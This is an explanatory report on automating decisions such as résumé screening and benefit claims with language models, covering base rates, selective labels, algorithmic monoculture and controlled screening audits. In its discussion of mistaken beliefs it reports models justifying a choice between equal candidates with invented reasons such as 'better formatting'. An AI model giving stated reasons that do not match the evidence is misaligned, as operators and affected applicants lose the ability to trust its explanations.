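# Automating decisions with language models at large scale: the risks when users misjudge what the system can do

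## What it means to hand decisions to a language model, and how people misjudge it

A language model is a system that is trained on text and answers written instructions in writing. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on language models. Employers, public agencies, insurers and schools use these models to sort job applications, benefit claims, grant proposals and essays, sometimes in the hundreds of thousands. Many of the resulting decisions are consequential, meaning they give or deny a person a job, money, care, a grade or a legal status.

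The operator is the person or body that sets up the model for a task and acts on its output. A reviewer sees the output on a case, before or after it takes effect, and can change the decision. The affected person is the applicant, claimant, student or grantee whom the decision is about. Operators and reviewers may overestimate the system's reliability and act on mistaken output, or underestimate it and reject a system that makes fewer mistakes than the staff it would replace.

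### One application, from intake to notice

*Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested language models as résumé screeners for 14 roles. One was backend software engineer, who builds the parts of a service that its users never see. The role calls for backend experience and three skills: building the interfaces through which programs exchange data, querying databases in SQL, and automated testing.

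An applicant uploads a résumé, and intake software extracts the text but may lose a table or a column. The operator has already written an instruction that gives the job requirements, the rule for advancing an applicant and the format of the answer. The screening program sends the instruction and the résumé to the model together. Both are in plain language, so the program has to mark which words are rules and which are only evidence.

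The decision interface is the form of answer the operator asks for, and it can change whether an applicant is shortlisted. Roy and colleagues compared six interfaces: a yes or no, a category from 1 to 5, a score from 0 to 100, a checklist of qualifications, a choice between two résumés and a ranking of four. One model, MiniMax-M3, gave the engineer's résumé an average score of 72.0 over repeated runs, and 59.5 after the researchers deleted three required qualifications. When they asked the same model for a yes or no, it shortlisted both versions every time, though a pass mark of 65 would have excluded the weaker one.

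A score becomes a decision only when someone sets a threshold, and a threshold that suits one model may not suit another. Roy and colleagues calculated the score that best separated each model's own yes answers from its no answers, which was 53 for MiniMax-M3 and 73 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A candidate scored at 60 would therefore pass with MiniMax-M3 but fail with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. An operator who swaps models but keeps the old threshold changes the hiring policy without meaning to.

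The output then goes into a record, ideally with the rules that applied at the time, and a recruiter reviews some or all of the cases. Finally, the applicant receives an invitation or a rejection, which does not have to mention the score, the threshold or the model.

Employers automated this kind of sorting long before language models. Older screening programs apply fixed rules to fixed fields, or a formula fitted to past records. *Hidden Workers*, a 2021 report by Fuller, Raman and colleagues from Harvard Business School and the consultancy Accenture, found that 48% of employers filtered applicants for middle-skill jobs on employment gaps of more than six months. Such a filter treats the same gap the same way every time, but it cannot distinguish a gap caused by a difficult pregnancy from one caused by idleness, and it cannot mark an essay.

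A language model accepts any task that someone can put in plain words. It may well pick up from a cover letter that a gap in employment was due to a pregnancy, which is useful. But it returns fluent text whether or not the input contains what the task needs. To fit a scoring formula, an operator had to collect old decisions and their outcomes, and the same records could show how often the formula went wrong. A language model needs no past cases, so the operator can write a paragraph of instructions and sort real applications the same day, with no error rate to look at. Castleman, Shen and colleagues, in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, observe that many organisations rely on general-purpose models without adapting them to the task, and point to anecdotal evidence of recruiters who use them without their employer's approval.

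The model may also answer differently when given the same input again. Roy and colleagues ran each résumé through the model 20 times to allow for this, even though they had set the randomness setting to zero.

### Accuracy, validity, consistency and calibration

People who call a system reliable may mean any of four properties, and a system can do well on one and badly on another.

Accuracy is the share of cases in which the output is right. If an agency knows the correct outcome of 1,000 old benefit claims and the model matches it on 930, its accuracy on those claims is 93%. Accuracy can't be measured this way in hiring, because nobody learns how the rejected applicants would have done in the job. Castleman and colleagues warn against using human ratings in place of known outcomes, since human screeners make biased and mistaken choices too.

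A valid screener responds to what should matter for the decision, which Castleman and colleagues call criterion validity, and ignores what should not, such as a name or an unrelated hobby, which they call discriminant validity. They derive two rules that a tester can apply without an answer key. If Ana has every relevant qualification that Ben has and at least one more, a valid screener must prefer Ana. If their relevant qualifications are identical, it must treat them as equals and should abstain, meaning that it declines to decide and passes the case to a person. Satisfying both rules is only a minimum requirement, because they do not cover the common case in which Ana and Ben each have a relevant qualification the other lacks.

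A system is consistent if it gives the same case the same answer when someone reruns, rewords or reorders it. Roy and colleagues showed four models two résumés of unequal strength and asked for the better one. All four picked the stronger résumé more often when it came second, and two picked it less than half the time when it came first. Consistency doesn't prove validity, though, because a filter that rejects every résumé with a six-month gap is perfectly consistent.

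Calibration is how closely confidence matches the share of answers that are right. If a model labels a hundred claims "90% sure" and 70 of them are right, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points. The confidence a reader perceives also matters, because a tidy, well-argued paragraph can make a reviewer feel sure of an answer even if it states no percentage.

Over-reliance means accepting a system's output more often than its accuracy warrants, as when a caseworker approves 99% of the recommendations from a system that is right 85% of the time. It can result from automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation and discount evidence against it. For example, a recruiter with an applicant's degree certificate open on the screen might still reject the applicant because the system's output reads "no degree".

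### Five mistaken beliefs, and the opposite mistake

Over-reliance usually rests on some particular belief about the system, and it helps to know which, because the remedies differ.

An operator may assume that the text given to a model is enough for a decision. A two-line summary of a grant does not show what the project will do, yet a model will still return a verdict on it. This happened when US officials gave ChatGPT short descriptions of humanities grants. A clerk with the same summary could ask for the file. A model could decline to decide, but Castleman and colleagues note that many real systems do not allow this.

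Operators can also misjudge a system by assuming from a few good answers that it will do well on all cases. For example, an operator might try ten obvious applications, get ten sensible verdicts and go live. With a human colleague this inference is often fair, since somebody who handles hard files well can generally manage easy ones. But Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, describe the abilities of leading AI systems as "jagged", meaning that a system may succeed at difficult tasks and fail at simpler ones. In hiring, Castleman and colleagues found models weakest where two candidates differed by a single qualification, and a quick trial on obvious cases leaves those pairs out.

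Operators can also wrongly assume that the model interprets a term as they do. An operator might write "required" to mean that anyone without the qualification should be rejected, but MiniMax-M3 kept shortlisting the engineer's résumé after it no longer listed three required qualifications. Roy and colleagues point out that a missing requirement might call for rejection, a further check or an authorised exception, and that an operator who does not specify which leaves the choice to the model's interpretation. "Relevant experience" and "urgent need" can cause the same problem.

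Many operators ask the model to explain its answer and assume that the reason it gives is the real one. When Castleman and colleagues gave models equally qualified candidates, some outputs acknowledged the tie but then justified a pick by "better formatting", although the two résumés had similar formatting. Roy and colleagues examined 2,098 comparisons in which an attempt to manipulate the model had failed to change its decision, and found new problems in the stated reasons in only 8. However, they add that a match between the reasons and the résumé does not establish how the model reached its decision.

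The belief that a reviewer will catch the errors is probably the most reassuring of the five, because it makes the other four seem harmless. But a recruiter who opens only the shortlisted files won't see a good applicant whom the model ranked 400th. Even a reviewer who opens every file needs the source evidence, a defined thing to check and the authority to act on a discrepancy, as Roy and colleagues stress. Experiments have also found that biased recommendations shift reviewers' decisions.

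The opposite mistake is to distrust a system that outperforms the people it would replace. Field experiments in the United States and India have documented discrimination by human screeners, so they are not a neutral baseline. Overruling a machine can also make things worse. Roy and colleagues cite Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), who linked managers' overriding of hiring recommendations to shorter stays in the job. Those recommendations came from job tests, not language models, so the finding is more relevant to the habit of overriding than to any current product.

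The World Economic Forum's *Hiring with AI doesn't have to be so inhumane* (2025) offers evidence closer to language models. Researchers randomly assigned applicants either to an interview led by an AI system or to a conventional process, in which software ranked résumés and recruiters chose from the top. Of the candidates from the AI interview, 53% succeeded in a later interview with a human, against 29% from the conventional process. An employer who dismissed this large gap out of hand would be making the mistake just described. Still, the article promotes the interviewing product, and its writers describe the experiment as their own. The experiment compared the AI interview with older software plus recruiters, not with recruiters alone, and it is not surprising that one interview predicts success in another better than a résumé does. The job performance of the people hired would be a stronger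 test.

### How many employers and agencies use such systems

People often claim that 90% of employers use AI to screen applicants. Castleman and colleagues repeat the claim with an "allegedly", citing a World Economic Forum article and a newspaper. The article states, without naming a source, that more than 90% of employers use "some form of automated system" to filter or rank applications. The claim very likely comes from the Harvard report *Hidden Workers*. An earlier World Economic Forum article, *Automated hiring systems are ‘hiding’ candidates from recruiters* (2021), summarized that report, and Fast Company Middle East explicitly cites the report as proof that the vast majority of companies screen résumés with AI.

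In January and February 2020, Fuller and colleagues surveyed 2,275 senior leaders at firms with at least 50 employees in the United States, Britain and Germany. They found that 63% of the employers had a recruitment management system, software that helps recruiters find, score and schedule candidates. The survey's well-known figures are the 94% who used "their" system to filter or rank middle-skill candidates and the 92% who did so for high-skill ones. The wording suggests that these are shares of the employers that had a system, in which case the shares of all employers surveyed are roughly 59% and 58%. The criteria included degrees, years of experience, criminal records and gaps in employment. Fuller and colleagues describe such software as powered by AI, but they ran the survey almost three years before ChatGPT appeared, and it does not measure screening by language models.

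The Forum's 2025 article also reports that 88% of companies use "some form of AI" for initial screening. *Hidden Workers* gives 88% as the share of employers who believed their process was shutting out qualified high-skill candidates for not matching exact job criteria. The article makes the same complaint in the paragraph that contains its 88% figure, which may therefore be a misreported version of the one in *Hidden Workers*, though there is no proof of this.

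A more current figure, from SHRM, the US association of human resources professionals, is much lower. Its December 2025 survey of its research panel, for *The State of AI in HR 2026*, found that 27% of organisations used AI of any kind in recruiting and 39% used it anywhere in human resources, while 54% had none there and no plans to adopt it that year. Polls by Resume Genius, which sells résumé-building tools, give far higher figures. Bramwell's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI* reports that 79% of 1,000 hiring managers said their companies used AI somewhere in hiring, and another Resume Genius survey, of 1,500 people, put it at 87%. Much of the gap comes from the question asked, since using AI to schedule an interview counts as use. In the poll of 1,000, 35% said their companies screened or ranked applications with AI, which is not so far from SHRM's 27%.

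Estimates of AI use also depend on whether they count firms or people. The Federal Reserve (2026) compared surveys from late 2025, including one estimate that 18% of US firms use AI and another of 78%, which weights each firm by its number of employees. Large firms are more likely to use AI. SHRM found it in the human resources departments of 60% of organisations with 5,000 or more staff, against 33% of those with fewer than 100. A job applicant is therefore more likely to encounter such a system than the share of employers using one would suggest. SHRM also found that 56% of respondents do not formally measure the success of their AI investments, which makes it easier for the beliefs described above to persist.

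*Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (GovExec, 2026) counts 3,611 uses at 56 US federal agencies, up from 1,757 a year earlier. Only 1,818 had reached deployment or a pilot, according to the Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). The inventory covers every sort of AI, from pattern recognition to chatbots, and most entries may have nothing to do with deciding anyone's case. NASA alone accounts for 425 entries. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution told FedScoop that part of the growth may reflect better reporting. Agencies differ widely in how they disclose "high-impact" uses, which must meet minimum rules for managing risk, so the inventory is weakest on the uses most relevant to this report. Neither the inventory nor SHRM's survey covers the marking of schoolwork, and figures of similar quality on that are hard to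 find.

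## What theory predicts about errors at large scale

An operator who measures a system will probably look first at its accuracy, but a highly accurate system can still produce many wrong denials.

### One hundred thousand claims

A hypothetical agency uses a language model to decide 100,000 benefit claims, 90,000 from eligible people and 10,000 from ineligible people. The model wrongly denies 3,600 of the eligible claims (4%) and wrongly approves 1,000 of the ineligible ones (10%). That makes 4,600 mistakes, so the model's accuracy is 95.4%.

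The error rate among denials is much higher. The model denies 9,000 ineligible claims as well as the 3,600 eligible ones, so 29% of its 12,600 denials are wrong. An operator who hears "95.4% accurate" may well assume that only about one denial in twenty is a mistake. Eligible claimants outnumber ineligible ones by nine to one, so even a low error rate among them produces many wrongful denials relative to the number of claims that should be denied. Ignoring such proportions is known as the base-rate fallacy.

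Accuracy also counts wrongful denials and wrongful approvals equally. A model that wrongly denied 1,000 people and wrongly approved 3,600 would be 95.4% accurate too, and an agency that worries more about hardship than overpayment should much prefer it.

Suppose the agency now has a reviewer spend four minutes on each denial. This takes 840 hours, or about five months of full-time work. If the reviewer reverses 40% of the wrong denials, 1,440 people get their money and 2,160 do not. Nobody looks at the 1,000 wrong approvals, because the review covers only denials.

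None of these inputs comes from a real agency. The 40% in particular is a guess that only experiments on reviewers could replace with a realistic figure, and the sum assumes that the reviewer never overturns a correct denial. Halving and doubling each input in turn shows which ones matter most:

| Input changed | Model's accuracy | Share of denials that are wrong | Wrong denials left after review |
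|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.4% | 29% | 2,160 |
| Model denies 2% of eligible claims | 97.2% | 17% | 1,080 |
| Model denies 8% of eligible claims | 91.8% | 44% | 4,320 |
| Model approves 5% of ineligible claims | 95.9% | 27% | 2,160 |
| Model approves 20% of ineligible claims | 94.4% | 31% | 2,160 |
| 5% of claims are ineligible | 95.7% | 46% | 2,280 |
| 20% of claims are ineligible | 94.8% | 15% | 1,920 |
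| Reviewer reverses 20% of wrong denials | 95.4% | 29% | 2,880 |
| Reviewer reverses 80% of wrong denials | 95.4% | 29% | 720 |

The number of people wrongly left without money depends mainly on how often the model denies eligible claims and how many of those denials the reviewer catches. The mix of eligible and ineligible claims barely affects this number, but it greatly affects how reliable a denial is. If the ineligible share falls from 10% to 5%, accuracy rises slightly, to 95.7%, while the share of denials that are wrong jumps to 46%. An agency that tests a model on one mix of claims and uses it on another could therefore see accuracy rise even though its denials have become less reliable.

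Keeping the clerks might still have been worse for claimants. If clerks wrongly denied 6% of eligible claims, that would be 5,400 people, and an agency that rejected the model out of distrust would wrongly deny 1,800 more people than if it had used the model. But twenty clerks have different habits, so a claimant who reapplies may be approved by another clerk, whereas a model that misreads one kind of payslip will probably misread it in every claim that includes one.

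### Why operators rarely learn of their mistakes

Operators often cannot notice errors in time, because the outcome that would prove a decision right or wrong appears only if the decision goes one way. In *The Selective Labels Problem*, Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) illustrate this with bail. A court finds out whether a defendant will skip the hearing only if the judge releases the defendant.

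Employers also never see how the applicants they reject would have performed. Suppose an employer hires 50 people whom a model recommended, and 40 of them do well. That 80% success rate would be poor if 90% of the rejected applicants would have done well too.

D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes meeting the problem as a graduate student advising a company that made very small loans. The company wanted to know whether a model could make better decisions than its loan officers. If the model rejected a loan that the officers had approved, the company's records showed whether the borrower had repaid it. But if the model approved a loan that the officers had rejected, there was no repayment record to check.

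The two kinds of mistake also hurt different people. A lender loses money on a bad loan and can count the loss, but a wrongful refusal mostly harms the applicant, and the lender never sees that harm. An operator who adjusts a system in response to the mistakes they can see will therefore tend to make it stricter, whether or not it was too lenient.

Selective labels can also keep unjustified distrust from being corrected. Suppose officers reject 400 of 1,000 applications, and the model would have approved 100 of those 400. On those 100, the model would make 100 fewer mistakes than the officers if every applicant would have repaid, and 100 more if every applicant would have defaulted. These cases account for all of the uncertainty in the comparison, which spans 200 mistakes per 1,000 decisions. If the model is better because it identifies good borrowers whom officers reject, a sceptical lender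 who never follows those recommendations will never find out.

Researchers often fill in the missing outcomes with rules of thumb, such as extrapolating from the people who were accepted, according to *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022). This works if rejected applicants resemble accepted ones with similar files, but an officer may have rejected someone for a reason that was never recorded. In that case, the data yield only a range of possible answers, according to *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026). Getting a single answer requires assuming that the recorded information accounts for who was selected and that every kind of applicant had some chance of selection. When a language model decides alone, the first assumption is easier to satisfy because the operator can store everything the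 model read, but a strict pass mark violates the second because nobody below it is accepted.

A randomised trial solves part of the problem, as D'Amour explains using a result by Ben-Michael and colleagues. In an invented example, a lender randomly assigns 1,000 applicants to officers working alone, who approve 600, of whom 540 repay. It assigns another 1,000 to officers who see the model's advice, and they approve 650, of whom 595 repay. Because the assignment was random, both groups should contain about the same number of good borrowers. The officers with the model must then have turned away about 55 fewer of them, and they also made 55 bad loans instead of 60. The lender learns how the two methods' errors differ without learning how many good borrowers either one missed. However, the trial doesn't test the model acting alone, and D'Amour says it can only narrow the range of possible results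 for that case.

The problem is milder for benefits and schoolwork, where an agency can reopen a denied claim to check whether the person was eligible, and a teacher can mark an essay again. Errors there stay unknown mostly because checking costs money. Which errors are easier to notice may also differ. A bad loan shows up when the borrower stops paying, but a wrong benefit payment can continue unnoticed. Wrongful denials of benefits may be easier to notice because the claimant has a reason to complain.

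### When many employers share a model

The errors discussed so far are those of a single operator. In a monoculture, many decision makers rely on the same model or vendor, so their errors coincide. The term comes from farming, where one disease can destroy the harvest of a region that grows a single crop.

Suppose five employers each reject 60% of applicants. If they decide independently, the chance that all five reject the same person is 0.6^5, or about 7.8%. If all five use the same score and pass mark, they all reject the same 60% of applicants. If three share a score and pass mark and the other two decide independently, all five reject about 22%. Different pass marks also reduce the share rejected everywhere. If all five use the same score but one rejects only 40% of applicants, 40% are rejected by all five.

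*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) measures this overlap by dividing the share of people who fail everywhere by the share that independent decisions would produce. A result of 1 means no more overlap than chance. For the five employers with an identical score, the result is 60% divided by 7.8%, or about 7.7.

Accuracy does not measure how often different models fail the same people. In experiments, Bommasani and colleagues trained small groups of prediction models on credit and census records. In some groups every model learned from the same records, and in others each model had its own batch from the same source. The error rates were nearly identical, but the models trained on the same records generally failed the same people more often. Buying models from different vendors may therefore not be enough to make errors independent if the vendors used similar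 training data.

Sharing a large pretrained model, which developers can adapt to many tasks, had less predictable effects. In tests on photographs, the errors of models built on a shared pretrained model overlapped less than those of models trained from scratch, the opposite of what the researchers expected. Errors overlapped more when the researchers left the shared model unchanged and added a simple layer on top than when they retrained all of it. An employer who only writes instructions for an off-the-shelf language model also leaves it unchanged, so this finding is a reason for concern. However, the experiments used much older models and did not test written instructions.

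Independence is a useful baseline, but it describes human hiring poorly. Bommasani and colleagues point out that human recruiters also agree with each other, because their firms want similar things or because they share the same prejudices. Some of this agreement is justified, since someone who has not passed the bar exam should be unable to get work as a lawyer anywhere. A ratio above 1 therefore needs explaining, but its cause may be innocent.

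### Does monoculture shut more people out?

The most prominent objection to monoculture is that it can exclude the same people everywhere they apply. Bommasani and colleagues argue that one rejection does an applicant little harm, but that rejection by every employer, school or lender prevents a person from taking part in society as an equal. Kathleen Creel, one of those colleagues, and Deborah Hellman argue elsewhere that such exclusion is a problem even if the people excluded do not belong to any recognised group.

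Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reply that monoculture does not change the number of jobs. Suppose 100 people apply to the five employers, and each employer has eight vacancies, 40 in all. With one shared score, the same 40 people pass every screen and fill the 40 jobs. With independent screening, about 92 people pass at least one screen, but only 40 of them get jobs. Either way, 60 people end up without a job. The 7.8% and 60% figures are both correct, but they are the shares of people who fail every screen, not the shares who end up without work. Even with a shared ranking, someone rejected by one firm may be hired by the next, because once the first firm has hired its favourite, the runner-up is at the top of the list.

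Whether this answers the objection depends on what a place on a shortlist is worth. Creel argues in a manuscript that applicants whom an algorithm screens out never had a chance at the job, and that they could reasonably reject the arrangement if there were an easy alternative, such as adding some randomness to each firm's screening. Hedden and Raghavan compare these applicants to a sports team that misses the playoffs, which still had a chance when the season began. They accept that an interview can bring practice and encouragement, but think that passing a screen is usually of little use to someone who doesn't get the job. Evidence from real screening doesn't settle this yet. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied 4 million applications and found that more people were screened out everywhere they applied than would be expected if the screening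 decisions were independent. But they had no measure of applicants' quality and could not see whom employers finally hired.

The reply depends on the number of places being fixed. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that a shared score would leave more people without work if every firm hired anyone above a set score, but they consider this unrealistic because independent scoring would then have to create extra jobs. The condition is quite realistic for benefits, since an agency is supposed to pay everyone who qualifies, and wrongly denying one person does not free up a place for another. The same is true of an exam with a fixed pass mark. Hedden and Raghavan extend their reply to loans and college places, which are limited in roughly the way jobs are, and leave open whether it applies to medicine and criminal justice.

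Another worry is that one model will leave the same people jobless year after year. Hedden and Raghavan answer that any decent algorithm accounts for new credentials and recent performance, so its ranking will change. They add that several algorithms can keep excluding the same person too. Suppose one firm ranks three candidates A, B, C, another ranks them C, B, A, and each hires its top choice. B gets no job, even if both firms reverse their rankings the next year. Their reply is less convincing when unemployment itself lowers a person's score. Many employers already filter on employment gaps, which grow with every failed round of applications. If a shared model penalises gaps, the people it leaves out this year will probably rank lower next year.

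Monoculture could also concentrate the exclusion on one group, such as older applicants. Hedden and Raghavan show that this risk depends on the biases of the available algorithms. If each algorithm ranks some group at the very bottom, a single shared algorithm is certain to shut a group out, while a mixture may leave every group with some jobs. If none of them is that extreme, a shared algorithm cannot exclude a whole group, but a mixture still could by chance. We can't tell from theory alone which case is closer to a real labour market.

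### Does a shared model pick worse people?

Even if monoculture leaves the same number of people in work, it may put the wrong people in the jobs. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that this can happen even when the shared algorithm is more accurate than the recruiters it replaces. (Raghavan is also one of the two authors who defend monoculture against the exclusion objection.)

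In one model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool, in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own recruiters or with an algorithm available to both. The two firms' recruiters make independent errors. The algorithm is more accurate than either firm's recruiters, but it gives both firms the same ranking.

The firm that hires first gains from the better list, but the firm that hires second may lose because its rival has taken the top name and it must hire the second. If it had used its own recruiters, it would often have got their first choice. Under the first of the proof's two conditions, an independent first choice is better on average than the second name on an equally accurate shared list.

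If the algorithm is only slightly better than the recruiters, a firm whose rival uses it may therefore do better with its own recruiters. As the algorithm improves, it reaches a level of accuracy where the gain from hiring first exactly offsets the loss from hiring second, and the firm is indifferent between the algorithm and its recruiters. But the rival's use of the algorithm still hurts the firm, because a more accurate rival leaves weaker candidates behind, which is the second condition. At this level of accuracy, both firms would be better off if both used recruiters. When the algorithm is slightly more accurate than this, each firm prefers it whatever the other does, and the two people they hire are still worse on average than the two the recruiters would have picked.

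This proof shows that the loss is possible but gives little indication of how common or large it is. A sufficiently accurate algorithm causes no such loss, because it finds the two best candidates. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) sets a limit on the loss in a related model and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. Hedden and Raghavan give the limit as a factor of two, meaning that firms acting in their own interest achieve at least half the best possible total. That limit still allows a serious loss, though they add that the loss is usually much smaller.

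They also ran simulations with 1,000 candidates in which each assessment contained some random error. Separate algorithms chose better candidates than one ordinary shared algorithm, but a shared algorithm that averaged all the separate assessments did best. However, somebody has to produce those separate assessments. Running one language model 20 times and averaging the scores would not have the same effect, because repetition evens out random variation but does not correct a misreading that the model makes every time.

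The objection Hedden and Raghavan find perhaps the most compelling again involves the selective labels problem. Employers learn how a certain kind of applicant performs only if someone hires a few. If all employers use a model that underrates foreign degrees, they may hire few people with such degrees, and there will be little evidence that the model is wrong. If they use several models, one may rate these applicants higher, and the work of those hired can then help employers correct the mistake.

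Hedden and Raghavan proved a version of this for a simple case with two options, one better than the other, where everyone picks whichever has done better so far. An early run of bad luck can make people abandon the better option for good. One such run is enough to mislead everyone if they all share the same information, but if they form separate groups, every group has to be unlucky. If each of three groups has a 20% chance of getting stuck on the worse option, the chance that all three do is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%.

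Hiring weakens this effect, because firms cannot all employ the same top candidate and have to try people further down the list. In a simulation of 100 candidates over 200 rounds, separate models still did better than one ordinary shared model, but the simulation unrealistically assumed that every firm could see how its rivals' employees performed. A single model could also be designed to explore by giving extra credit to applicants about whom little is known. In data from one Fortune 500 company, an algorithm of this kind selected a more diverse set of candidates than algorithms that simply ranked people by estimated quality. Hedden and Raghavan worry that employers would not want such an algorithm, since each would have to accept a less promising candidate today for the sake of better choices later.

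## Controlled tests of models that screen job applicants

Nobody learns how rejected applicants would have performed, so some researchers test screening models on résumés they write themselves. If they copy a résumé and delete one qualification the job requires, they know in advance which version is better.

### Pairs with a known answer

Castleman and colleagues collected 186 job postings, mostly related to technology, from the recruitment platform Greenhouse. A language model split each posting into required and preferred qualifications and wrote a base résumé that met exactly the required ones. It then produced weaker versions by removing one, two or three required qualifications, stronger versions by adding one, two or three preferred ones, and reworded versions with the same qualifications. The researchers checked samples by hand. The full test had 6,809 résumé pairs.

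The right answers follow from two rules, which the researchers call axioms. A candidate who has every relevant qualification the other has, and at least one more, should win. Candidates with the same relevant qualifications should tie.

The model could choose the first résumé, choose the second or abstain. Criterion validity is its success rate on the unequal pairs:

criterion validity = unequal pairs in which the model chose the stronger candidate ÷ all unequal pairs

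Abstaining on an unequal pair counts as an error. A coin flip, which never abstains, would score 50%.

In one pair, the extra qualification was a technical degree "or equivalent practical experience". One fictional applicant, Zackery Koch, had a computer science degree from Harvard, while the other, Matthew Friedman, listed no education. Koch had every relevant qualification that Friedman had, plus the degree, so the first axiom requires the model to choose Koch. Seven of the eight models tested on this pair abstained, so the pair adds one to the denominator for all eight models but adds one to the numerator for only one.

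This example also shows that a constructed answer can be disputed. The posting accepted experience in place of a degree, so a tie would be reasonable if Friedman's past jobs were good enough. In another pair, the stronger candidate's only advantage was a sentence in the summary about technical curiosity and a passion for industry trends. Six of nine models rated that pair a tie, and many recruiters might too.

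The results below cover all the unequal pairs. Each range gives the score on résumés that Claude wrote, then the score on résumés that Gemini wrote.

| Model | Year | One qualification apart | Three qualifications apart | Share of errors that were abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2025 | 87–93% | 99% | 93% |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 83–90% | 98–99% | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | 82–88% | 98% | 94% |
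| Gemma 3 12B | 2025 | 74–82% | 96–99% | 88% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2025 | 73–84% | 95–99% | 84% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2025 | 66–73% | 91–95% | 94% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2024 | 64–67% | 73–81% | 35% |
| GPT-4o mini | 2024 | 50–59% | 86–97% | 93% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2024 | 44–50% | 76–88% | 94% |

Claude Sonnet 4 did best, with an average of 96%. Because 93% of its errors were abstentions, it chose the weaker candidate in about 0.3% of pairs. The harm from an abstention depends on what the operator does next. A recruiter who then reads both files spends a few more minutes, but software that treats an abstention as a rejection turns away the better applicant.

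Larger and newer models generally did better, so models from late 2026 would probably score higher on these pairs than GPT-5, which dates from August 2025. But real résumés are harder. When Castleman and colleagues adapted anonymised résumés that people had posted on Reddit, criterion validity for software engineers fell by an average of 9 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from 97% to 92%, and Llama 3.3 70B from 72% to 43%.

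### When two candidates are equal

For the equal pairs, the researchers took two résumés with the same qualifications and gave them names, awards or club memberships that suggested a race and gender. The right response was to abstain, which most models did on fewer than 90% of these pairs. They generally did worse with awards and memberships than with names alone. For software engineers, correct abstentions ranged from 99% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 18% for Llama 3.1 8B.

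An operator needs to know how often a model abstains on both equal and unequal pairs, because a model that always abstained would score 100% on the equal ones. Llama 3.3 70B abstained correctly on 96% of equal software engineering pairs, but it also abstained on 26% of the unequal ones.

Rewording the instruction can shift a model from one kind of error to the other. When a person rephrased the instruction without changing its meaning, Gemma 3 12B's criterion validity fell from 96% to 69%, while its correct abstentions rose from 37% to 89%, apparently because it chose a candidate less often. Criterion validity fell by an average of only 6 points across all nine models, so an operator who relied on the average would not expect a drop as large as Gemma's.

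### How the decision interface changes the result

Roy and colleagues used a similar method in a study from November 2026, but varied the form of the models' answers. They wrote 210 résumés, 15 for each of 14 roles. Each set had a baseline, seven versions with required qualifications removed and seven with preferred ones added. They tested GPT-OSS-120B, released in August 2025, and the newer MiniMax-M3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Nemotron-3-Ultra, all of which have weights anyone can download.

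They also asked 15 people with expertise in the relevant fields to compare some of the versions. The experts agreed with the intended order in only 80% of 186 judgments, even though the forms highlighted every edit. Their 80% can't be fairly compared with Claude Sonnet 4's 96%, because Castleman and colleagues' test used different résumés. But an operator who rejects a model for scoring below 100% may find that a human screener doesn't reach 100% either.

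Removing a required qualification should make the model's judgment less favourable. The table gives the share of the 14 roles in which it did, meaning that the model either shortlisted the résumé less often over 20 runs or gave it a lower average score on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Yes/no, one removed | Score, one removed | Yes/no, three removed | Score, three removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
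| MiniMax-M3 | 7% | 86% | 36% | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 50% | 79% | 86% | 100% |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 0% | 79% | 14% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 71% | 100% | 79% | 100% |

Scores reflect missing qualifications better than yes-or-no answers do. However, the table counts any fall in the score, and a fall of two points excludes an unqualified applicant only if the threshold lies between the old and new scores.

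When a checklist asked about each qualification separately, all four models reliably detected when a preferred qualification had been added. They were much less reliable at detecting when a required one had been removed. DeepSeek-V4-Pro detected 87% of the removals and MiniMax-M3 only 26%. An employer using MiniMax-M3 would therefore get checklists that mark many missing qualifications as met.

Models also assign their own weights to requirements that the employer lists as equal. For the backend engineer, Roy and colleagues estimated that removing the database experience lowered an applicant's score by about 20 points with GPT-OSS-120B, while removing automated testing lowered it by about 4. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, removing automated testing raised the score by about 2 points.

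When a model compares candidates directly, the order in which they are listed affects the result. Nemotron-3-Ultra picked the stronger of two résumés 58% more often when it was listed second, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 45% more often. In rankings of four résumés, the strongest did best when listed last. But Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), who tested other models and allowed ties, found in *The Audit Decides the Verdict* that the candidate listed first had a small advantage, about a tenth of a place in a ranking of four. An operator therefore can't correct for order with a fixed rule, and would have to run each comparison in several orders to see whether the result holds.

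Even a description of the employer can change the scores a model gives applicants. In *Signal or Noise?*, Varshney and Ganuthula (2025) added a paragraph to the prompt describing the firm as either a multinational or a start-up. GPT's scores changed markedly, while Claude's hardly changed. Employers may want scores to reflect the kind of firm they run, but two firms using the same model for the same vacancy can apply different standards without knowing it.

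### Why audits of race and gender disagree

In a name-substitution audit, researchers give a model the same résumé under different names. The method comes from field experiments on employers. In the best known, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) sent out fictitious applications, and those with distinctively White names got 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, repeated this kind of experiment with 14 models, each of which judged 24,024 pairs of otherwise identical applications. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, called back only the White-named applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black-named applicant in 443. The difference of 510 is 2.12% of all pairs, slightly larger than the 1.6-percentage-point gap a field experiment found among 108 large US companies. None of the 13 later models favoured White names. GPT-5.4-mini, from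 March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or gender.

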